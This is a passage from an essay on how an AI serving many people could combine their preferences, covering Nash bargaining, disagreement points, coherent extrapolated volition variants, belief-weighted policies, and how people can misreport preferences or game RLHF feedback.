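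Garrabrant's reply works if the AI can bind itself to a policy, as it also had to do after the coin toss for the kidney. The result depends heavily on how many decisions the policy covers. In the earlier series of decisions, each time the AI acted, either Alice or Bob gained 3 points and the other lost 1. An AI that bargained over each decision separately would never act, because someone would always fall below the baseline. If it bargained over the whole series at the start, it would act every time, because each person would expect to gain 1 point per decision.

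### Choosing the disagreement point

The Nash rule protects people only from falling below the disagreement point, which isn't necessarily the baseline. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so there are no failed talks to set the disagreement point, and it has to be chosen another way. It could be the anti-utopia point, which gives each party its worst available result, or the random-dictator point, which lets one party decide everything after choosing it at random with probability equal to its weight. It could also be the result of doing nothing.

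These choices matter just as much for an AI that serves people. The table shows how the 100 units are divided when utilities are linear and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

| If the talks fail | Alice's and Bob's units without agreement | Alice's and Bob's units under the Nash rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They live as they would without the AI | 30 and 30 | 54 and 46 |
| Neither gets anything | 0 and 0 | 60 and 40 |
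| A random dictator takes everything | 60 and 40 on average | 60 and 40 |
| Alice seizes 20 of Bob's units | 50 and 10 | 74 and 26 |

In the last row, Bob gets 16 units more than if he refused, but he ends up below his baseline of 30. Alice gets the extra units because of a threat she never has to carry out. If Bob's baseline were 45 instead of 30, he would be worse off in the second row than without the AI.

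Treutlein gives an example in which both players can choose what they would do if the talks failed. If they pursued their own interests, each would get 3. But one of them can threaten an action that would lower their own payoff by 1 and the other player's by 6. When the Nash rule uses the outcome of this threat as its disagreement point, the threatened player gets only 2.5. A designer who wants everyone to endorse the result therefore has to keep such threats out of the disagreement point, which requires deciding what people would have done without them.

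A bargain that beats everyone's individual baseline may still fail to satisfy a group that could do better on its own. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each if they all act alone. Two of them could get 5 each by cooperating without the third, who has little to offer them. The Nash rule gives the pair 4.33 each and the third player 5.67. All three do better than they would alone, but the pair would prefer to leave and get 5 each.

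### Parliamentary extrapolated volition

In the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition, every person has a delegate who represents what that person would want after extrapolation, and the delegates bargain over what the AI should do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested such a parliament for moral theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version based on proportional chances voting, in which an option with 1 per cent of the votes has a 1 per cent chance of winning.

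Thomas Cederborg explains in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the delegates negotiate as if chance will settle the vote, although it won't. This gives a majority a reason to make concessions, since on that assumption even a small minority might win. It also makes the random dictator the disagreement point, because a delegate who reaches no agreement votes for whatever the person they represent likes best.

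Cederborg found that this starting point rewards people who want to harm others. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital that accepts the criticism and gives an example. Suppose 1 per cent of people really want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven has a utility of 1, nothing has 0 and hell has −100, then an ordinary person's expected utility under a random dictator is

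$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01$$

Ordinary people would therefore rather get nothing than leave the matter to chance. The 1 per cent can demand that the AI use all its resources as they wish in return for not creating hell, and everyone else's delegates will agree.

The 1 per cent gain even more power if they want something worse. If their hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, ordinary people's expected utility at the disagreement point would be −9.01, so their delegates would accept a milder hell nine times as bad as heaven is good. That is slightly better for ordinary people than the disagreement point, but they would surely prefer a world without the AI. Nobody in this example is bluffing, so an AI that can detect lies would reach the same agreement.

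### The opposite fault of majority rule

Removing chance from the vote takes away the hateful minority's advantage, but also the majority's reason to compromise. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers AIs that satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires choosing any option that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. That option wins every vote, so the AI chooses it. The result is the same if people vote on lotteries.

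Cederborg notes that a majority in ordinary politics would rarely start a civil war over something it barely cares about. A powerful AI removes that restraint because it can persecute a minority without the majority risking or losing anything.

A weighted sum handles this case better, as long as the scales are reasonable. If 51 people in the majority each gain 1 point and 49 people in the minority each lose 1,000, the majority gains 51 points in total and the minority loses 49,000. The Nash rule excludes the persecution altogether if the disagreement point is life without the AI.

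Cederborg suggests giving people a say over preferences that concern them. The AI would count a preference about a man called Steve only if the preference expressed concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI counting it. In the example of hell, the AI would then ignore the wish to torture everyone else, and the threat would disappear. But the rule depends on deciding which preferences are about whom. The two followers of ancient Egyptian religion disagreed about a pile of stones, so this rule wouldn't settle their dispute.

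### Kosoy's two-stage bargain

Vanessa Kosoy wants the AI to serve the people alive at its launch. She proposes removing preferences about other people's experiences at first and restoring them later. Her disagreement point is that everyone dies, because she expects an unaligned AI to kill everybody if there is no aligned one.

Suppose death has a utility of 0 for everyone and the AI can give everyone a good life, worth 10. A thousand fanatics would each gain another 5 points if the AI punished one heretic, whose utility would then be −90. Under the equal-weight Nash rule, the AI gives everyone a good life but has a 9.8 per cent chance of punishing the heretic. His expected utility is about 0.2, barely better than death. Kosoy raised this problem for famous people whom millions would like to hurt, and thought the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would treat them better. In this example, that rule lowers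 the chance of punishment to about 3 per cent, however many fanatics there are.

Her two-stage proposal goes further. It divides everything that matters to person i into their own experiences x_i, other people's experiences x_{−i}, and things that nobody experiences directly, y. The AI then changes each utility function as follows:

$$(D_iu_i)(x_i,x_{-i},y)=\max_{x'}\,u_i(x_i,x',y)$$

This evaluates every outcome as if other people's experiences were exactly what person i would like them to be, so what actually happens to other people makes no difference to i in this stage. Kosoy calls this "denosing" because it removes nosy preferences.

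In the first stage, the AI uses these changed utility functions to bargain, with everyone's death as the starting point. Each fanatic's utility is now 15 whether or not the AI punishes the heretic, as if the punishment had already happened. The heretic still cares about his own life, so the AI gives everyone a good life and punishes nobody.

The AI then evaluates this result using people's real utility functions, and everyone gets 10. These utilities become the disagreement point for the second stage, in which the AI bargains again using the real functions. The fanatics may now ask for the punishment, but any chance of it would put the heretic below 10, so the AI has to refuse unless it can offer him something he values more than avoiding that risk.

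The second stage also allows trades. Suppose Alice and Bob each get a private world, and each world contains something that disgusts the other person but hardly matters to its owner. The AI will remove both things. People who care about each other can use this stage to improve each other's lives.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that someone's own experiences can include another person. A fanatic might want to experience the heretic's suffering in every detail, which could require the AI to simulate a suffering copy of the heretic. If the AI treats this as the fanatic's own experience, the first stage allows it, and the heretic must then bargain from a starting point that includes his copy's suffering. If the AI treats the copy as another person, the fanatic gets an experience he would hate, such as sharing the heretic's greatest pleasures. Kosoy hoped that a more general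 mathematical theory could exclude running other people's minds from such preferences, but that theory still had serious problems.

The operation also leaves preferences about y in place. Someone who would rather have no people at all than any suffering might consider every outcome worse than everyone's death, so no agreement would be possible. For such people, Kosoy suggested a stronger version that ignores their preferences about y too. The other participant asked who would decide whom it applies to, and worried that it might silence altruists who fear that the future will contain terrible suffering. Kosoy was willing to use it on people who would truly choose extinction to prevent suffering, and thought there were few of them. Those people would still have positive weight but might not endorse the outcome.

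The proposal guarantees everyone else a result better than death. This amounts to endorsement only if Kosoy is right that people would otherwise die. If they would otherwise go on living ordinary lives, someone rich and powerful today could lose a great deal and still be better off than at her disagreement point, which is death.

The bargain does not include beings that the AI creates. One participant asked whether people could fill their private worlds with low-status inhabitants to lord it over. Kosoy said that they could, and that this might be bad but she still preferred it to extinction.

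Arbital discusses a similar danger for coherent extrapolated volition, a case in which 90 per cent of humanity would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. The proposed safeguard is to extrapolate what the project's contributors would want and let them accept or reject the whole plan. If they reject it, the AI makes a new plan that leaves out every part of people's extrapolated wishes that would lead to acting without concern for others if it had the power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down. This might protect the artificial people, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

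## When people hold different beliefs about what will happen

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and so far Alice and Bob have agreed on all the facts. In the original cake example they disagree, and Critch and Russell use it to show that an AI with fixed weights can then fail to choose a policy that everyone would prefer.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will be red and a 10 per cent chance that it will be green. Bob's probabilities are the other way round. Neither cares about the colour. As before, half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake 30. They have to choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

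The robot could split the cake whatever its colour. It could also give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, which amounts to a bet on the colour. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice and Bob get if the cake is red | Alice and Bob get if it is green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always split | 20 | 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
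| Settle the bet | 27 | 27 | 30 and 0 | 0 and 30 |

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Red cake is worth as much as green cake, so the robot makes the same choice whatever the colour, unless two options tie for best. That happens only when Alice's weight is exactly one third or two thirds. At one third, the robot could use the colour to choose between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice could then expect 20 at most. At two thirds, Bob could expect 20 at most. Every fixed weighting therefore leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

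### How the weights shift

The robot can settle the bet if it applies the weights to whole policies before it sees the cake, using each person's own probabilities. It then maximises Alice's weight times the utility Alice expects, plus Bob's weight times the utility Bob expects. Each expectation adds up the results for every observation the robot might make, multiplied by the probability that person gives it. So the robot can find the best policy by taking each possible observation o separately and choosing the action a that maximises

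$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[u_A \mid o,a] \;+\; w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[u_B \mid o,a]$$

Here P_A and E_A are probabilities and expectations according to Alice, and P_B and E_B are the same for Bob.

Critch and Russell prove that every policy that is Pareto-optimal by people's own beliefs maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, even with many observations and decisions. The AI uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person. It also multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave in advance to everything the AI has observed.

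Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is now above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60 per cent sure of their colour, the new weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would split the cake. Both would want that, since the bet would then be worth only 18 to each.

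This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. The robot behaves as if one person, Alice or Bob, is right about both the facts and what matters, and the colour of the cake is evidence of which one. Critch calls this link between facts and values a fiction, but mathematically the robot must act as if it were true.

Over a long future, the AI settles a small bet with every observation. Suppose it observes a series of events that each have a 60 per cent chance of happening. Alice always gives them a probability of 60 per cent, and Bob 50 per cent. After 100 typical observations, Alice's weight is about 7.5 times Bob's. After 1,000, it is more than 500 million times his. If utility were logarithmic and the AI divided 100 units after the first 100 observations, Bob would get about 12, far below his baseline of 30.

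Bob loses this much because he never learns from what happens. If he had given a 1 per cent chance to Alice's view of the whole series being correct, his probability for the observations could never have fallen below a hundredth of hers, so his weight couldn't have fallen below a hundredth of hers either. He could still have ended up with one unit in a hundred. Someone who gave a probability of zero to an event that then happens loses all weight permanently.

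### Approval before and after

Suppose Alice and Bob would have split the cake without the robot, so each has a baseline of 20. Both endorse the bet beforehand. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and no longer endorses the bet.

Adam and Bill, the boys who needed medicine, also both approved of a gamble that one of them would regret. But they agreed on the odds, and the gamble raised their total expected utility. Alice and Bob approve of the bet on the cake only because each expects the other to lose, and the bet lowers their total utility from 40 to 30 whatever the colour.

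The Nash rule doesn't prevent this if it uses each person's own beliefs. Splitting the cake gives neither of them any gain over the baseline, while the bet gives each an expected gain of 7, so the rule selects the bet. The essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Critch and Russell's theorem as people betting their weights, and suggests combining it with a bargaining rule that has baselines. Nobody would then expect to lose, but Bob could still end up with nothing. To protect him afterwards as well, the robot would have to give each person at least 20 whatever the colour, which leaves only the even split.

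Critch told Daniel Filan in an interview about this work that he doesn't recommend running an AI this way. He wanted to know what would make people most willing to share one. If a plan could be improved for one party without making the other worse off, the first party may needlessly get less than it could by walking away, and nations that walk away might fight over AI or race to build it. But he worries that people will agree to a policy that looks excellent by their own beliefs and then suffer badly because those beliefs were wrong.

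Filan pointed out that the stock market also rewards people who know more, and that it seems stable. Critch replied that people have revolted against it, as in Occupy Wall Street, and that it gives a great deal of resources to those who can afford to make the best predictions.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this kind of agreement carries no moral weight, even before anyone loses. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a free bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want their traditional way of life to disappear and think the bridge will bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. The rest treasure that way of life and think the bridge will bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but each group would oppose it if it accepted the other's forecast.

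Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. An outside observer who wants to respect these people can draw only on their reasons, which conflict. Their agreement therefore gives the observer no reason either to build the bridge or to oppose it.

In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a rule requiring two thirds of the vote to pass it, because each group believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side. People could agree on how to govern an AI in the same way.

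Agreements like these also cause a mathematical problem for a planner that has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function and follows every unanimous preference. Mongin proved that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, such a planner must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, and that under the stronger version of the Pareto principle no such planner is possible. Critch and Russell's AI avoids this result because it does not use one set of probabilities for everyone. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar conflict for a broad class of planners with more flexible beliefs.

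Mongin extends his objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other group wants only the second, but each accepts the effect it dislikes to get the one it wants. Mongin thinks their agreement is still spurious. But the two cases are very different for endorsement, because here both groups get what they expected and still prefer it to having no bridge. In the original case, at least one group is wrong about what it will get.

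### Which agreements an AI should follow

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) propose that the planner follow people's shared preferences only when they also agree on the relevant probabilities. In their example, two men consider a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but the planner need not approve, because they disagree about who will win. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* proves that under this restriction the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. A robot that averaged Alice's and Bob's beliefs equally would give red a probability of 50 per cent, and if it also weighted their utilities equally, it would split the cake.

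But averaging can discard what people know. Suppose three horses are racing. Alice knows that the first won't win, Bob knows that the second won't, and each thinks the remaining two are evenly matched. Both then give the third horse a probability of one half, and so does any average of their beliefs. Yet together they know enough to be certain that it will win. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, raise this objection, known as complementary ignorance. A planner who followed what Alice and Bob agree on would choose a 51 per cent chance of a prize over a bet on the third horse for the same prize.

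*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, gives the right answer in a case like this. The products for the first two horses are zero, so all the probability goes to the third. But if one person wrongly gives an outcome zero probability, the planner does too.

Another approach leaves people's beliefs alone but restricts which agreements count. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) count a change as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief. The bet on the cake fails this test because Alice would prefer it to an even split only if the chance of red were above two thirds, and Bob only if the chance were below one third.

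Other deals between people with different beliefs pass this test. In one example, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90 per cent chance of success but doesn't dare to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is 30 per cent but is still willing to invest in return for half the profit. Both would accept the deal at either probability, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement. An AI could run this test without knowing what anyone believes, as long as it knew their utility functions. But the test only applies to changes that everyone already wants, so the AI would still need another rule for choosing between changes that help some people and hurt others.

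Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, judge a policy using every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. They describe two economists who bet on whether a pillow had a natural filling. Each was 90 per cent sure he was right. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, so the loser would pay the winner 100 dollars and the winner would spend 50 of it on a replacement. Each expected to make 35 dollars. But under any belief, the bet moves 100 dollars from one man to the other and destroys a pillow worth 50 dollars, so the criterion rejects it.

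With equal weights, this criterion also rejects the bet on the cake, because the total falls from 40 to 30 under every belief. If half a cake were worth 15 instead of 20, the total would be 30 either way and the criterion wouldn't reject the bet. The bet would still not count as an improvement under the no-betting test. The criterion also doesn't settle whether a policy is better when it looks good under one person's beliefs and bad under another's, which is the case for many important decisions.

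A very capable AI could more simply take the utilities from people and use its own best estimates of the probabilities. Some welfare economists have long recommended this, though Mongin complains that they don't say where the planner's probabilities should come from. Pivato and Tchouante defend choosing the weights separately from estimating the probabilities, because the first is an ethical problem and the second is a problem about evidence. This approach seems the best default for an AI that predicts better than the people it serves. But people won't always endorse it beforehand. Alice and Bob, for example, would both prefer a robot that settles their bet.

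### Whether shared information removes the problem

People with idealised preferences might share all their information, which would sometimes leave them with nothing to bet on. Suppose Alice and Bob both started with even odds on the colour. Alice then saw evidence that favours red by nine to one, and Bob saw independent evidence that favours green by nine to one. If they share what they saw, both return to even odds. The bet is then worth 15 to each of them, so both prefer to split the cake.

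People may be able to share information just by saying what they believe. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and put it back. Each sees only their own ball. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Anyone who hears both statements, including the two people themselves, can work out that each drew a white ball, so the total is two. The economist Robert Aumann proved a general result of this kind in 1976. If two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities must be equal.

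Critch doubts that these conditions hold for real people. People differ in their genes and cultures, so they start with different probabilities before they exchange any evidence. They also rarely know exactly what they disagree about. Two people might argue about whether losing some kind of privacy to AI would cause distress without noticing that they mean different things by "distress".

Brunnermeier and colleagues list three sources of disagreement: mistakes in reasoning, different information and different starting beliefs. Idealisation removes the first two by definition, but people with different starting beliefs may still disagree after sharing all their information. Critch and Russell's theorem is meant for this situation, since it assumes that each person already knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their mind.

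People also have to share information before they agree on the AI's policy, and someone who knows more may prefer to keep quiet and win the bets. Critch suggests that people could trade, with Alice giving up some of her weight in return for what Bob knows. An AI that already knew the relevant facts could tell everyone before they chose.

Evidence may never settle some disagreements. Suppose Alice wants a temple built because she believes it will save her soul, and the AI thinks this is almost certainly false. Under Critch and Russell's rule, the AI uses Alice's belief to calculate how much the temple is worth to her, and her weight stays the same because nothing the AI observes bears on the question. An AI that used its own probabilities would spend the money on something else. Alice would object beforehand, and she would have no reason to change her mind later because no event would show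 her that she was wrong.

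## People who misreport or reshape their preferences

So far we have assumed that the AI knows what everyone wants. If it has to find out by asking people, some of them can get a better outcome for themselves by misleading it.

### Lying about a compromise

Suppose an AI must choose among Alice's favourite option A, Bob's favourite option B, and a compromise C. The AI gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.55 and Bob's a weight of 0.45.

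| Option | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Total if both are honest | Total if Alice reports 0 for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3.15 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If both are honest, the AI picks C. If Alice reports that C is worth 0 to her, the AI picks A, so her utility rises from 7 to 10 and Bob's falls from 7 to 0. If Bob's baseline is 5, he would endorse C but not A.

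A smaller lie would also have worked, since any figure below about 4.3 is low enough. Range normalisation doesn't help, because Alice's best and worst options keep their scores of 10 and 0. Bob can't undo the lie by exaggerating how much he likes C, because its total is only 4.5 even if he gives it a 10.

The Nash rule limits how much one person's misreporting can harm another, but people can still gain by misreporting. With equal weights and a disagreement point of 0 for both people, the rule picks C if they are honest. If Alice reports C as worth 4, it picks a lottery with a one in six chance of A and a five in six chance of C. Her true expected utility is then 7.5 and Bob's is about 5.8. But if Bob reports honestly, the rule can't put him below his disagreement point, because it compares each outcome with that point using his own reported utilities.

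### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting, whatever other people report. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers voting rules that don't use chance and could select any of at least three options. If such a rule is strategyproof, it always selects the favourite of one fixed person. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives the theorem from a broader result about any procedure without chance, including those that ask people for numbers.

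If the AI can choose at random, a random dictatorship is also strategyproof. The AI draws one person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and picks that person's favourite option. Your report matters only if you are drawn, so you have no reason to misreport your preferences. In an unpublished paper, Hylland proved that with three or more options, no other strategyproof rule always picks everyone's shared favourite when there is one. This holds even if people report utilities instead of rankings.

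Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof and an example of what people can lose under a rule that keeps them honest. A thousand voters each have a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice. A random dictatorship never picks that second choice, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite. It also never picks C for Alice and Bob. If their chances of being the dictator equal their weights, Alice expects 5.5 and Bob 4.5, although C would give each of them 7.

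Slightly more is possible if only voters with certain utilities must be unable to gain by lying. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) studies a rule that picks an option outright if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise uses a random dictatorship. A voter can't gain by lying if the gap between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last. Alice's gaps are 3 and 7, so she doesn't meet this condition even when k is 1. The rule therefore gives people who care mostly about their first choice no reason to lie, but people who would be happy with a compromise may gain by it.

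Alice could lie safely because she knew Bob's utilities, but people can have a reason to lie even when they know only their own. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) assumes that people have only this limited knowledge and that every combination of utilities is possible. Unless one person decides everything, maximising a weighted sum of reported utilities then gives at least one person a reason to exaggerate. That person does better on average by giving their best option the highest possible score and their worst option the lowest. Range normalisation would stretch everyone's scores in this way, but people could still lie about the options in between.

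A rule could remove the reason to exaggerate by ignoring how strong people's preferences are, but a weighted sum of utilities needs that information. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) shows that any rule that makes honest reporting everyone's best strategy must ignore this strength if it also satisfies a continuity condition.

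An AI that makes many similar decisions can also use a method that Jackson and Sonnenschein described in 2007. If the AI knows how often someone like Alice is likely to find a compromise almost as good as her favourite, it can require her reports to match that frequency. She then does best to reject compromises only when she dislikes them most. The result is close to efficient when there are many independent decisions, but the method doesn't help with a single decision that settles everything.

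### Charging people for their influence

The usual way to encourage honest reports is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose one point of utility is worth one dollar to both Alice and Bob. Without Alice, the AI would choose B, so Bob loses 3 points if it chooses C instead and 10 if it chooses A. Alice pays the dollar value of Bob's loss multiplied by 0.45/0.55, to allow for the weights. If she reports honestly, the AI picks C, and she pays $2.45 and is left with 4.55 points. If she lies and gets A, she pays $8.18 and is left with 1.82.

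Some researchers want to use payments of this kind in AI training. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers several groups that each report what they want from a language model. If the developer maximises total welfare and charges nothing, groups can usually gain by misreporting, for example by pretending to like some answers less than they do. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies VCG to systems that learn from people's comparisons and defines a person's utility as the payment they receive minus their costs.

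That definition makes a dollar worth the same to someone whatever else happens. But a very capable AI might decide how much everyone owns and what there is to buy, which would change what a dollar is worth to them. Measuring preferences in dollars also gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more. The payments can also stop people from endorsing the result. If Alice's baseline is 5, she endorses C when it is free but not when it costs her $2.45.

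### Feedback that people might fake

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) warns that contributors who understand how the system combines their judgments can influence the model by choosing how they label answers and which comparisons they provide.

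Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model misreporting with k people who each compare n pairs of answers. A person's utility from an answer depends on its features and how much they like each one. A dishonest person compares the answers as if they liked different features. The developer wants the policy with the highest average utility.

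In one of their examples, one person cares only about feature 1 and another only about feature 2. Answer a has 0.5 units of each feature, while answer b has 0.75 units of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both people are honest, a has the higher total utility, 1 to 0.75. If the first person pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, the reported total for a falls to 0.5 while b's stays at 0.75, so the system chooses b. The first person gains 0.25 units of utility and the second loses 0.5.

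In the worst case, a single liar can reduce average utility from nearly the maximum to almost nothing by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. But methods that remove the incentive to lie can also lose most of the possible welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k people, the worst-case welfare of any such "strategyproof" method is at most 1/k of the best possible, or 1 per cent for 100 people.

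They get around this by accepting a small incentive to lie and assuming that the AI can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates how much each person likes each feature and uses the median of these estimates, with an allowance for estimation error. Suppose three people want a feature at levels 2, 5 and 9. The median is 5, and it stays at 5 if the third person asks for 1,000. With high probability, the most that a person can gain by lying is

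$$\text{constant}\times\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and κ is larger when the person's comparisons cover the possible policies less well. Four times as many comparisons per person therefore halve the bound.

The bound on lost welfare has two parts. One shrinks as more people take part. The other comes from errors in estimating their preferences and grows roughly in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of people and n is the number of comparisons from each. Doubling the number of people therefore requires about four times as many comparisons from each person to keep the second part constant. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so they show how the losses change with more data but not how large they would be. The welfare result also relies on the median being close to the average. If 60 people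 mildly want more of some feature and 40 desperately want less, the median preference is for more, even if the average is for less.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that are exactly strategyproof when a model makes many choices between two options and people's utilities add up across the choices. The developer can hold a separate vote on each choice. Nobody gains by voting for the option they like less, and nobody can exaggerate how much they care, because a vote records only which option someone picked. The developer could also draw a random person to decide each choice, and can train a single model whose random answers have the same expected effect on each person as those draws.

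Hylland's result doesn't apply to these methods because they cover a narrower range of preferences. They would not help Alice and Bob, whose choice between A, B and C can't be split into separate questions.

Drawing people at random can also lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people feel strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, because the AI will usually draw someone from the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in four sets of real choices (about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers), and the method lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. But some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data did worse than if the model had chosen at random.

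They also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, approaches a strategyproof vote of this kind if people's choices are perfectly consistent and the model faces the same questions in use as in training. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples of successful lying, the methods estimate each person's utilities separately, so a person can gain by exaggerating the strength of their preferences.

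### What accurate inference doesn't prevent

If the AI could read people's preferences directly, Alice's lie would fail. But she could still change the facts that the AI reads.

Alice might teach herself to hate compromise, perhaps by joining a movement that treats any deal with Bob as a betrayal. Once C is truly worth less than about 4.3 to her, the AI correctly picks A. This makes her better off even by her old preferences, which put A at 10 and C at 7. But the change is risky. If Bob turned out to have the weight of 0.55 and Alice 0.45, valuing C at 0 would get her B, which is worth nothing to her. Variance normalisation would increase the benefit of such changes even more, since it lets a man who accepts only one option outweigh billions of people.

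A rule based only on present preferences cannot distinguish this strategy from an honest change of mind. Alice may not know which it was. People often come to care more about a cause after joining others who fight for it, and few join to influence an AI.

Alice could also keep her preferences and make a threat. Suppose she builds a device that takes 2 points from both her and Bob unless the AI picks A. The total for C falls from 7 to 5, and A wins with 5.5. The AI gives in because it knows exactly what everyone wants and what the device will do. The device never goes off, so Alice loses only what she spent on building it. She would have no reason to build it if the AI were known to ignore threats, but such an AI would have to accept a lower total if someone built one anyway. Bargaining rules have a similar weakness, because a threat can change the disagreement point.

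If the AI gives every person equal weight, Alice can gain influence by making copies of herself. With one copy, there are two Alices and one Bob, and C still beats A, 21 to 20. With two copies, A wins, 30 to 28. Groups could do the same more slowly by having many children and raising them to share their values. The AI could make copies share their original's weight, but a copy who has lived a separate life for twenty years might reasonably object to counting for less than other people. Kosoy proposes counting only the people alive when the AI is launched, which removes the incentive to make copies after the launch but not before it.

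Alice might also try to change the weights. If her weight were above 0.7, the AI would pick A even if she reported honestly, so she has a reason to lobby the developer to raise it. Wojtowicz and colleagues require developers to fix the weights before anyone reports their preferences, so that the reports can't affect them. But they point out that this leaves a lot of power with whoever sets the weights.

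### Advocates, lie detectors and old data

Kosoy argued that when several people share an AI, each has a reason to misrepresent their utility function, even if the AI is good at learning what a single user wants. She suggested giving each user an AI advocate that bargains for them as well as possible. Users would have no reason to lie to their own advocate, and skilled strategists would have no advantage. The advocates could still mislead the bargaining system, so she didn't expect the result to be the ideal bargain.

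The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that advocates would gain by overstating how many outcomes their clients consider worse than no agreement. In Kosoy's proposal, everyone dies if there is no agreement, so an advocate could rule out certain outcomes by claiming that its client would rather die than accept them.

Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide, with equal weights and linear utilities, and death is as bad as having no units. If their advocates are honest, the Nash rule gives them 50 each. If Alice's advocate claims that she would rather die than get less than 60, and the AI believes it, she gets 60 plus half of the remaining 40, or 80. But if both advocates make this claim, no division gives both people at least 60, and Alice and Bob die.

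Only the danger of a breakdown discourages the advocates from claiming more, so Dai concluded that the talks must have some chance of breaking down. He compared the problem to an AI race, in which each party gets the benefit of taking a risk but bears only part of the harm. If failure meant something milder than death, the advocates would have less to fear from lying, and the talks would fail more often.

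Dai's conclusion is plausible if the advocates are unsure about each other. If they could predict each other perfectly, one might claim 60 and the other 40, and neither could gain by asking for more. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by “multimatum”*, describe a procedure that leads two such parties to an efficient compromise without payments. The two take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. But this procedure is for two parties, whereas Kosoy's bargain would include everyone alive.

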